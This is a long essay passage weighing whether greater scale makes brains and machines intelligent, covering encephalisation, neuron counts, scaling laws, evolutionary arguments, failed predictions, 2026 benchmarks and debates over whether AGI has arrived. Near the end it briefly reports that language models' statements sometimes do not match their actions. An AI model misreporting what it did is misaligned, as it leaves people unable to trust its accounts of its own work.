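Neither brain mass nor its share of body mass puts humans first among animals. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as ours. A human brain makes up only about 2% of the body's mass, while *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives a figure of 10% for a shrew. These figures are a problem for Cantlon and Piantadosi's argument that people owe their intelligence to greater capacity rather than a new faculty. If they are right, brain size ought to be a rough guide to intelligence across species, and an engineer might hope to get a cleverer machine by building a bigger one.

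### The encephalisation quotient

Harry Jerison proposed a better correction, the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which he set out in 1973. It compares an animal's brain with the brain expected of a typical mammal of the same body mass:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass<sup>2/3</sup>), with both masses in grams

The power 2/3 means that expected brain mass grows more slowly than body mass. If one animal is eight times as heavy as another, its expected brain mass is four times as large, because 8<sup>2/3</sup> = 4. The idea is that running a body takes a certain amount of brain, and whatever is left over is available for thinking.

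A 65 kg person has an expected brain mass of 0.12 × 65,000<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 194 g. The actual mass is about 1,350 g, which gives an EQ of about 7. The masses below are rounded, and individuals vary a good deal.

| Species | Body | Brain | Expected brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 1,350 g | 194 g | 7.0 |
| Capuchin monkey | 3 kg | 70 g | 25 g | 2.8 |
| Chimpanzee | 45 kg | 400 g | 152 g | 2.6 |
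| Gorilla | 120 kg | 500 g | 292 g | 1.7 |
| African elephant | 5,000 kg | 4,600 g | 3,509 g | 1.3 |

Humans have the highest EQ, but the capuchin outranks the gorilla. *Comparative anatomy of the encephalon of new world primates* describes capuchins' behaviour as often comparable to that of chimpanzees, but gorillas still do better than capuchins in cognitive tests. Gorillas have a low EQ largely because they are heavy. Similarly, a person who went from 65 kg to 130 kg would drop from an EQ of 7 to 4.4 without any change in their brain.

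In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues found that overall brain size predicts the cognitive ability of non-human primates better than EQ does. In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), however, Deaner says that some correction for body size is probably needed, since men generally have larger brains than women but there are no consistent sex differences in IQ. Later studies had similar results. MacLean et al. tested self-control in 36 species and found that absolute brain volume best predicted success. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* reports that, across 41 primate species, memory performance correlated with total brain size but not with EQ.

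*A farewell to EQ* proposes a much smaller correction for body size. In some primate species one sex is much heavier than the other, and presumably both are about equally intelligent, so the difference between their brain sizes indicates how much extra brain a bigger body needs. This gives an exponent of about 0.27 instead of 2/3. Dividing the brain masses in the table by body mass<sup>0.27</sup> gives the gorilla a score 2.6 times the capuchin's, the chimpanzee 2.8 times and the human 8.4 times. This order is much more believable, but the elephant scores 8.9 times as high as the capuchin, slightly above the human, so a correction that works for primates still fails for elephants.

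### Counting neurons

Mass may be the wrong thing to measure. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent developed a way to count brain cells by grinding the tissue into an even suspension of nuclei. Researchers stain the nuclei that belong to neurons and count samples under a microscope. Azevedo et al. (2009) used this method on the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons per brain.

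Brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel notes that a cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 g. She found that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as large, so a big primate brain holds far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size would.

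Humans follow the primate rule. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. We have about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee, in a brain three to four times as heavy. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, which is remarkable for its number of neurons but follows the same rules as other primate brains.

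The often-quoted figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that data from four brains can only place the average for men between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Among those five, the lightest brain had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest had 63 billion. Even the lowest count is about twice the estimate for a chimpanzee, so the conclusion that humans have more neurons than other apes still holds. But brain mass may be a poor guide to the number of neurons in a particular person.

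### Elephants, whales and small-brained relatives

An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that 97.5% of one African elephant's 257 billion neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, among other things. The elephant may need these neurons to control its trunk or to process very low-pitched calls. Its cerebral cortex, the region heavily involved in reasoning and planning in humans, had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex.

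This supports the idea that neurons in the cortex matter most, although it also shows how easily people can change the measure to suit the winner they expect. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that intelligence depends on the neurons of the cortex and cerebellum together, a count that would place elephants well above humans.

Pilot whales are a harder case. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex (the largest part of the cortex), more than any other mammal studied, including humans. They counted cells in small samples of tissue and scaled up the result, a method called stereology.

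Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) dispute such figures in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They processed half of one minke whale's brain into a suspension and estimated 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex, whereas an earlier stereological study had given 12.8 billion. They suspect that the stereologists sampled too little tissue. The group had already predicted, from related land mammals, that the pilot whale would have only about 3 billion cortical neurons. Counting a pilot whale's neurons by the same method would test the figure of 37 billion more directly. If that figure is right, either people have greatly underestimated how intelligent pilot whales are or the number of cortical neurons is a poor measure of intelligence.

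Some of our extinct relatives also had small brains. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, stood about a metre tall and had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. Excavators found stone tools in the same deposits. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, weighed about as much as a small modern human, between 40 and 56 kg according to *Homo naledi, a new species of the genus Homo*. Its brain was no larger than those of *Australopithecus*, the ape-like hominins that lived before our genus.

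*Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* argues that the species shared symbolic or emotionally significant behaviour with larger-brained humans. Much of the case depends on whether *Homo naledi* buried its dead, which other researchers dispute. The tools from Flores are better evidence that a brain of about 400 g can support behaviour beyond that of living chimpanzees. If so, the brain's organisation or what its owner learned from others mattered. Fossils can't show which. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) explains that researchers have to infer the structure of an extinct brain from casts of the inside of the skull, which record the brain's outer shape but not the connections between its neurons.

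### From larger brains to larger networks

The argument that size will also make machines intelligent has three premises:

1. Among animals, intelligence rose as brains grew.
2. The larger brains kept to a common plan, so growth itself made the difference.
3. Artificial neural networks resemble brains in the respects that matter here.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in a 2023 essay for The Intrinsic Perspective that enlarging artificial networks should make them more intelligent. He thought scaling up works in AI "for the same reason evolution gets to intelligence via increases in brain size". An animal's brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy from its food, but a network can keep growing as long as somebody pays for the computers. Hoel therefore saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and called it "human hubris" to think that experts would keep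 their advantage over AI forever.

Hoel also compared the size of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with that of the human brain, using figures he described as rough. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Hoel guessed that only 20 to 50 trillion of them serve abstract thought, so a network ten times larger than GPT-4 would be getting close to that range.

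Premise 1 is loosely true, especially among primates, but it is a correlation. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection tends to enlarge a brain only where the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. The big brains that biologists can study are those whose size was useful, so they don't tell us what would happen if someone simply added neurons to a monkey.

Premise 2 holds better within primates than across mammals, since Herculano-Houzel's counts show that rodent and primate brains grow by different rules. The human brain also changed in ways besides size, and Hoel himself mentions that we have more white matter, which carries long-distance connections, than other great apes. The forum post *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* suggests that the pivotal change in human evolution was culture, which lets many brains search for good ideas together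 and keep the results after individuals die. People have gone from stone tools to computers in the last 50,000 years without matching brain growth.

Premise 3 is the least secure. A parameter is one number by which a network multiplies a signal, whereas a synapse is a living structure whose strength can change from moment to moment and whose effect depends on the chemistry around it. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to accurately imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. But much of what a neuron does may be irrelevant to intelligence, in which case counting synapses would overestimate what a machine needs. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) adds that the brain consists of many specialised parts with different designs, so its total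 number of neurons is a poor comparison for the size of a single network. About four fifths of our neurons, for example, are in the cerebellum.

### What enlarging a network does

Engineers don't have to rely on the comparison with brains, because they can build networks of different sizes and measure the results. At DeepMind, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to their average error in predicting text:

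L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

L is the error, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of words or pieces of words in the training text. The error falls as N grows, but a larger network does not reduce the part of the error that depends on D.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives an error of about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters would lower it to 1.89, and infinitely many only to 1.85. The researchers trained a model of this size and found that it beat an older one with 280 billion parameters, because the older model had learned from less than a quarter as much text. Other researchers later corrected the constants in the formula, but it remains true that a small network with more experience can outperform a large one with less.

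A small drop in this error can make a big difference to what a model can do. If a problem takes ten steps and every one has to be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve the whole problem about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. A commenter on Hoel's essay cited research arguing that many abilities of larger models seem to appear suddenly because of this all-or-nothing scoring, while the underlying improvement is smooth.

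Hoel acknowledged that progress might stall for a while if data ran out or training became too expensive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, transcribed in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*. He said that training ever larger networks on ever more text "will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet".

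Sutskever also used a graph of brain mass against body mass, but drew a different lesson than Hoel did. When both axes are in powers of ten, mammals lie close to a straight line. *An observation on self play* reports that he was struck by the steeper line for hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. If brain mass doubles while body mass increases by half, for instance, the slope is log 2 / log 1.5, or about 1.7, compared with 2/3 in Jerison's formula. Sutskever took this as a biological precedent for a different kind of scaling, and suggested that AI might find one too.

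The graph is suggestive at best, because it shows that hominid brains grew unusually fast relative to their bodies but does not measure intelligence. The steeper line could reflect a new kind of brain or, as Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts suggest, more of the same kind.

In the same talk, Sutskever recalled an argument he had made ten years earlier. Neurons are slow, so in a tenth of a second a brain has time for only about ten steps in a row. If artificial neurons are similar enough to real ones, a network with ten layers should be able to do anything a person can do that quickly. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a forum post, calls the argument extraordinarily dubious because it treats an artificial neuron as equivalent to a biological one. Sutskever stated that assumption openly, but Beniaguev's result suggests ten layers may be far too few to copy ten steps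 of real neurons.

Language models have improved a great deal since that talk. Developers also changed how they train the models, for example by giving them practice on problems with checkable answers and more time to work before replying. Most companies keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the recent improvement came from size. It would be a mistake to credit all the improvement to bigger networks, or to treat the limit on text as a limit on AI.

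### The argument from evolution

Evolution offers another reason to think machines can be intelligent, one that doesn't depend on brain size. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or any understanding of what it was producing. Engineers can plan, so they should be able to produce intelligence too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it.

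Evolution's success is good evidence that a physical process can produce intelligence, unless one believes that God or something else non-physical intervened. It doesn't show that a digital computer can be intelligent, because evolution worked only with living cells, the ingredient Jaeger thinks machines lack. It also doesn't show that building AGI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine two ways to argue that it is.

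One possible route to artificial general intelligence is to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons exist in all the animals alive at a time. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per simulated second, and nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate a full billion years in one year, a computer would have to do 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> calculations a second. Their estimates range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, depending on the level of detail, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could reduce the computation by selecting directly for intelligence, which nature never did, but Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

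Another argument is that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom object that our existence can't show by itself that intelligence was easy to evolve, because any creatures intelligent enough to ask would find that evolution had produced them. This would be true even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life.

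Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. On one view, we should think of ourselves as a random sample from the observers who actually exist, so we learn little from the fact that we evolved. On another, our existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. If we started out undecided between easy and hard evolution, the second view would make easy evolution about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as probable. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence, so they also look for evidence that works under the first view.

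Some evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved good memories and tool use independently of our lineage, and crows evolved them independently of apes. If we needed these abilities in order to evolve, our existence guarantees that they arose among our ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that they arose anywhere else. Since they did arise elsewhere, they were probably not very hard to evolve from that starting point. The first nervous system may still have been hard to evolve, and so may the step from crow-like or ape-like intelligence to ours.

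The timing helps with those gaps. If burglars have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed, then even a lock that would normally take a million years must have opened within the hour in the cases we hear about. We therefore can't tell from their times how hard each lock was, but we can limit how many hard locks there can have been, because with a great many, most successful burglars would finish just before the hour was up.

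An evolutionary step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period during which the Earth can support life. In the simplest model, if a planet completes n hard steps in time, the chance that it does so within the first 80% of the period is 0.8<sup>n</sup>. Humans seem to have appeared about 80% of the way through this period, since the Earth may have about a billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, the chance of being this early is about 21%. With a hundred, it is about 1 in 5 billion, so if the model is roughly right, our evolution can't have depended on hundreds of hard steps.

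The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, when the human brain tripled in size. But the model can miss one kind of luck, because the timing would look the same if most nervous systems that evolve quickly are dead ends that can't grow into human-level minds and the Earth happened to get a better kind. Engineers could also reach a dead end, although they can abandon a design and start again.

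## What machines have done that they were said never to do

Evolution offers only indirect evidence about what engineers can build, but when a critic names a task that no machine will ever do, we can wait to see whether one does it. Under the heading of "various disabilities", Turing collected claims that no machine would ever be kind, have a sense of humour, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly, think about itself or do something really new.

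Turing thought some of these claims were confused. A machine whose parts all work makes no "errors of functioning", but it can still make "errors of conclusion", for instance by generalising from too few examples. It can think about itself in the sense that its own program can be the subject of its calculations. He supposed that someone might get a machine to enjoy strawberries and cream, but thought it would be idiotic to try.

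Current language models learn from examples, use words properly and often draw wrong conclusions. To enjoy strawberries or fall in love, a machine would have to be able to feel, and no display of skill can establish whether it could.

### Doing something new

Lovelace remarked that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, and this later became the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, or never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him often, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the objection assumed that anyone who knows a set of facts immediately knows everything that follows from them. Someone who writes a chess program knows all its rules but still has to run it to find out how it will play.

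In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game it made a move that, by its own estimate, a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

A more recent example comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s. The conjecture is that if removing any single line from a network of points and lines never cuts one part off from another, then the network has a collection of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice.

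Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, are unimpressed by such proofs. They argue that models working on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mainly search through existing techniques and recombine them very quickly. But much of human mathematics works like that too. Turing asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work had not grown from seeds planted by their teachers. A machine that produces a correct proof nobody had before has produced something new in the ordinary sense.

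### "Never" and "not by this method"

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play "even amateur chess". He was responding to the economist Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to a program called Mac Hack, to the delight of AI researchers. He is reputed to have said that computers would never play good chess, but he was describing the programs of 1965 and made no forecast.

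In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that some programs might eventually beat anyone at chess, but that "they will not be exclusively chess players", because playing so well would take general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to about 200 million positions a second.

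Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018) that systems working purely statistically "cannot reason about interventions and retrospection". Suppose storms follow on 90% of the days when a barometer falls and on 10% of other days. Someone with only these records can use the barometer to predict storms. But they can't tell what would happen if they pushed the needle down by hand, because the figures would be the same if falling needles caused storms. They also can't tell whether yesterday's storm would have come if the barometer had been broken.

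Five years later, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 picked the right cause in 97% of pairs such as altitude and temperature, and answered 92% of a set of "what if" questions correctly. But in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin et al., 2023), 17 models did little better than guessing when they were given correlations between unnamed variables and asked what caused what. The models of 2023 apparently relied on causal knowledge picked up from text.

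Pearl himself explained in a 2023 interview that this was possible because language models learn from text written by people who already understood causes, rather than from bare observations. A model trained on text saying that moving a barometer's needle won't bring on a storm has information that no weather record contains. Pearl's mathematical point still holds, but it doesn't limit language models in the way he had expected.

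In March 2023, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", meaning languages that humans can and cannot learn naturally. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) traces this claim to Chomsky's view that humans have an inborn "language organ" and that language models lack one and merely predict patterns.

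Julie Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on English and on altered versions of it, including one that put a verb's grammatical marker four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily, which counts against the claim. But Imry Ziv and colleagues extended the comparison to other languages in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), and found that models usually learned the impossible version about as easily as the real one. The question is still open, and even if Chomsky is right, a machine that can learn inhuman languages could still speak human ones well.

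Of these four, only Hofstadter predicted that a particular kind of machine would never exist, and he was wrong. Dreyfus described existing programs, and Pearl and Chomsky described the limits of a method, so even if the machines had failed completely, other methods would have remained open.

### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is known as the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

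A critic can reasonably stop treating a task as a test of general intelligence after a machine does it. Before Deep Blue, it was plausible that world-class chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that fast search was enough, so chess was a worse test than people had thought. It is less reasonable for a critic to drop every test as soon as a machine passes it and never say what result would count as evidence of general intelligence.

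Critics can also appear to have moved the standard when they haven't. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) points out that ChatGPT can write a sonnet on demand, a task from Turing's 1950 paper, but asks whether this makes it intelligent. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing was answering, had demanded in 1949 that a machine write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Someone who holds that view today can dismiss ChatGPT's sonnets without changing the standard, though nobody can tell from reading a sonnet whether it meets that standard.

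Turing's own game shows how much the details of a test matter. He predicted that by about 2000, average judges would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a study in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was the person. According to Johnson, the judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of these contests.

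ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the judge's own words into questions, fooled judges 23% of the time in the same study. Fooling them 30% of the time, which is all that Turing predicted, is therefore not very impressive. But 73% is far more than ELIZA's simple tricks achieved, so the test did distinguish between the systems.

This result also bears on Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 argument that AI models cannot emulate the way people in a conversation keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions. The conversations lasted only five minutes and the judges were not experts, but machines now emulate dialogue well enough for most people to mistake them for humans.

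### The record in late 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that people find easy and machines find hard. Machines' scores on its first test, ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The latest, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then win. The score depends on how many moves the player uses compared with people. In March 2026 the best score by a leading AI system was 0.50%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* took an earlier, similar gap between people and machines as a sign that AI systems cannot learn independently.

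On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported far higher scores. The scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
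|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard score is better for comparing models, since all of them can use the same harness. But the other harness doesn't obviously give the machine an unfair advantage over people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI had found in July that two such memory settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With those settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. A very low score may therefore reflect the set-up more than the model's ability.

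ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of game levels. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and games without language test only a small part of that ability.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematical problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because between the two results Epoch corrected errors in many of the problems and cut the set from 50 to 43. But those changes couldn't plausibly explain so large a rise.

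In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second on its combined index of tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also led a preview of a new robotics test, with a score of 79.

AI agents did less well in one test of open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and the agents ran on models older than Astra. Still, doing research well seems to take more than solving problems that someone else has stated precisely.

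The blogger thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one person's judgement, though Dreyfus would have expected this kind of weakness. Thezvi had thought that models no longer had this problem, so it may come from how OpenAI trained this one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more general faults. Small changes to a task can cause models to make mistakes, and their statements sometimes don't match their actions.

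### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Chen and colleagues concluded in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI, as usually defined, already exists. As quoted by Daily Nous, they accept that no "bright line" separates systems with general intelligence from those without it, but people clearly have it and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

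They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes:

1. **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that leading models had reached the first two, and that the third is too much to ask, because few humans reach it.

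Much of the article answers objections. One is that models state falsehoods confidently, to which Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too. A commenter at Daily Nous objects that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge ends, whereas a model's mistakes are unpredictable. Another objection is that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. This is fair if the question is what a system can do now, but a slow learner may do badly when a task is new and examples are scarce.

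Chen and colleagues are harshest about the view that models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Whenever a model succeeds, defenders of this view can say that the problem was not new enough. Chen and colleagues regard a theory as dogma when its defenders keep moving the predicted failure just beyond the latest success. This criticism is fair when applied to anyone who has revised a prediction in this way, but it doesn't apply to Searle, who never predicted that machines would fail.

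Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite charge, that people who claim AGI has arrived have lowered the standard. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that some writers now treat high test scores as enough. They compare models to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among new photographs, but showed no sign of abstract thought beyond that task.

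The article's best evidence is an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. This matters for AGI because many jobs involve knowing when to hold back. Engineers can test for this ability and try to improve it. The economic evidence, which includes a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, is weaker because firms can be slow to adopt even very capable technology.

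Other replies reject the terms of the question. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that to have a mind is to function in the right way. Feser wants to settle what intelligence is before asking how to detect it. These are reasons to doubt that the models think, but defining AGI by the tasks it can do doesn't require functionalism to be true.

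The blog post *Turing cycles* argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the article's question is partly yes and partly no. That seems right about the systems of 2026, which surpass nearly everyone at some tasks and do badly at others that an ordinary office worker manages. The phrase "almost all" is too vague to settle how many such failures an AGI could have.

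A standard for intelligence can also be too high. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025) proposed that real intelligence means doing "more with less", by compressing what one knows and reasoning by analogy. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) objects that this would exclude almost everything intelligent that people do, because human expertise is itself narrow and brittle. If human intelligence is like that, a system of millions of specialised modules could qualify as AGI.

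### Contaminated and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith think the rising scores prove very little. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that companies used for years to advertise their models. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory, presumably because these had been in their training data.

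These two faults have opposite effects on scores. A model that has memorized the answers scores higher than it should, but many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct programs, which makes scores too low. The errors that Epoch corrected in FrontierMath also lowered scores, at least where the official answer was wrong. So a faulty test doesn't necessarily overstate what machines can do.

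Landgrebe and Smith have further evidence of leaks and manipulation. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the hidden option, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detected such leaks in all cases. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

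Newer problems can reduce the effect of leaks. Leading models at first solved about 23% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, which uses some programs that are not publicly available, while similar models solved over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so leaks explain only part of the gap.

On general intelligence, they concede that bad benchmarks "do not by themselves supply an empirical case against its possibility".

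Landgrebe and Smith do, however, make a checkable prediction, that machines will fail tests that developers cannot see during training and that testers continually renew. ARC-AGI-3 partly fits this description, because ARC Prize scored Astra on unpublished games. Astra's success is evidence against the prediction, but it isn't decisive, because all the games follow the same general format and developers can practise on the public ones, whereas Landgrebe and Smith have in mind a world that keeps changing in ways no format allows for.

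### What experts expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Critics of AGI sometimes cite this figure, but people who answered "very unlikely" may expect a different method to succeed. The survey also predates the results of 2026.

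For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about AGI itself. To qualify, a system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

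The remaining 20% includes the chances of delay, catastrophe, a ban and disagreement about whether a system qualifies, as well as impossibility. The typical expert on the panel therefore thinks AGI is probably possible. This is some evidence, but experts have no special insight if the obstacle is philosophical. Their forecasts may not be very reliable either, since the institute says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

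### Which arguments the results can test

Results like these can count against an argument only if it predicts that machines will fail at something we can observe. The arguments from Dreyfus, Denning and Jaeger make the clearest predictions of this kind, because they imply lasting weaknesses in judging what matters, in practical skill and in choosing problems. Machines have improved at judging what matters and at practical skill, but the rejected research papers suggest that in mid-2026 they were still poor at some part of choosing problems.

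Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is harder to test, because no list of successes can rule out failures in the enormous number of other situations. Each success does show one more kind of human behaviour that machines can learn in practice. LeCun's claim about systems trained on language alone has also become difficult to test, because many leading models now learn from more than text.

New theorems proved by machines don't refute Lucas, who accepted that a machine might match any particular human achievement. A machine that passed every test anyone could devise would not refute Searle, Block or Feser either, because their arguments concern what lies behind the performance.

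## The charge of wounded pride and what it can prove

When no test result could settle an argument, as with Searle's or Feser's, opponents sometimes question the motives behind it. They say that people deny machine intelligence because it threatens their sense of human superiority. This claim about what causes disbelief is easy to confuse with the milder claim that intelligent machines would hurt our pride. A person can be hurt by an idea and still believe it. Douglas Hofstadter thought machines might overtake us, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in a 2019 book that he told a room of Google engineers how much this prospect terrified him.

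### Turing on pride

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing listed five reasons why people thought machines could not be intelligent. The first was an unwillingness to admit that humanity could have "any rivals in intellectual power". He thought this was as common among intellectuals as among other people, since intellectuals had more to lose. The second was a religious feeling that trying to build such machines was irreverent. He called both reasons "purely emotional" and said they did not really need refuting, though building the machines would probably have some effect on people who held these views.

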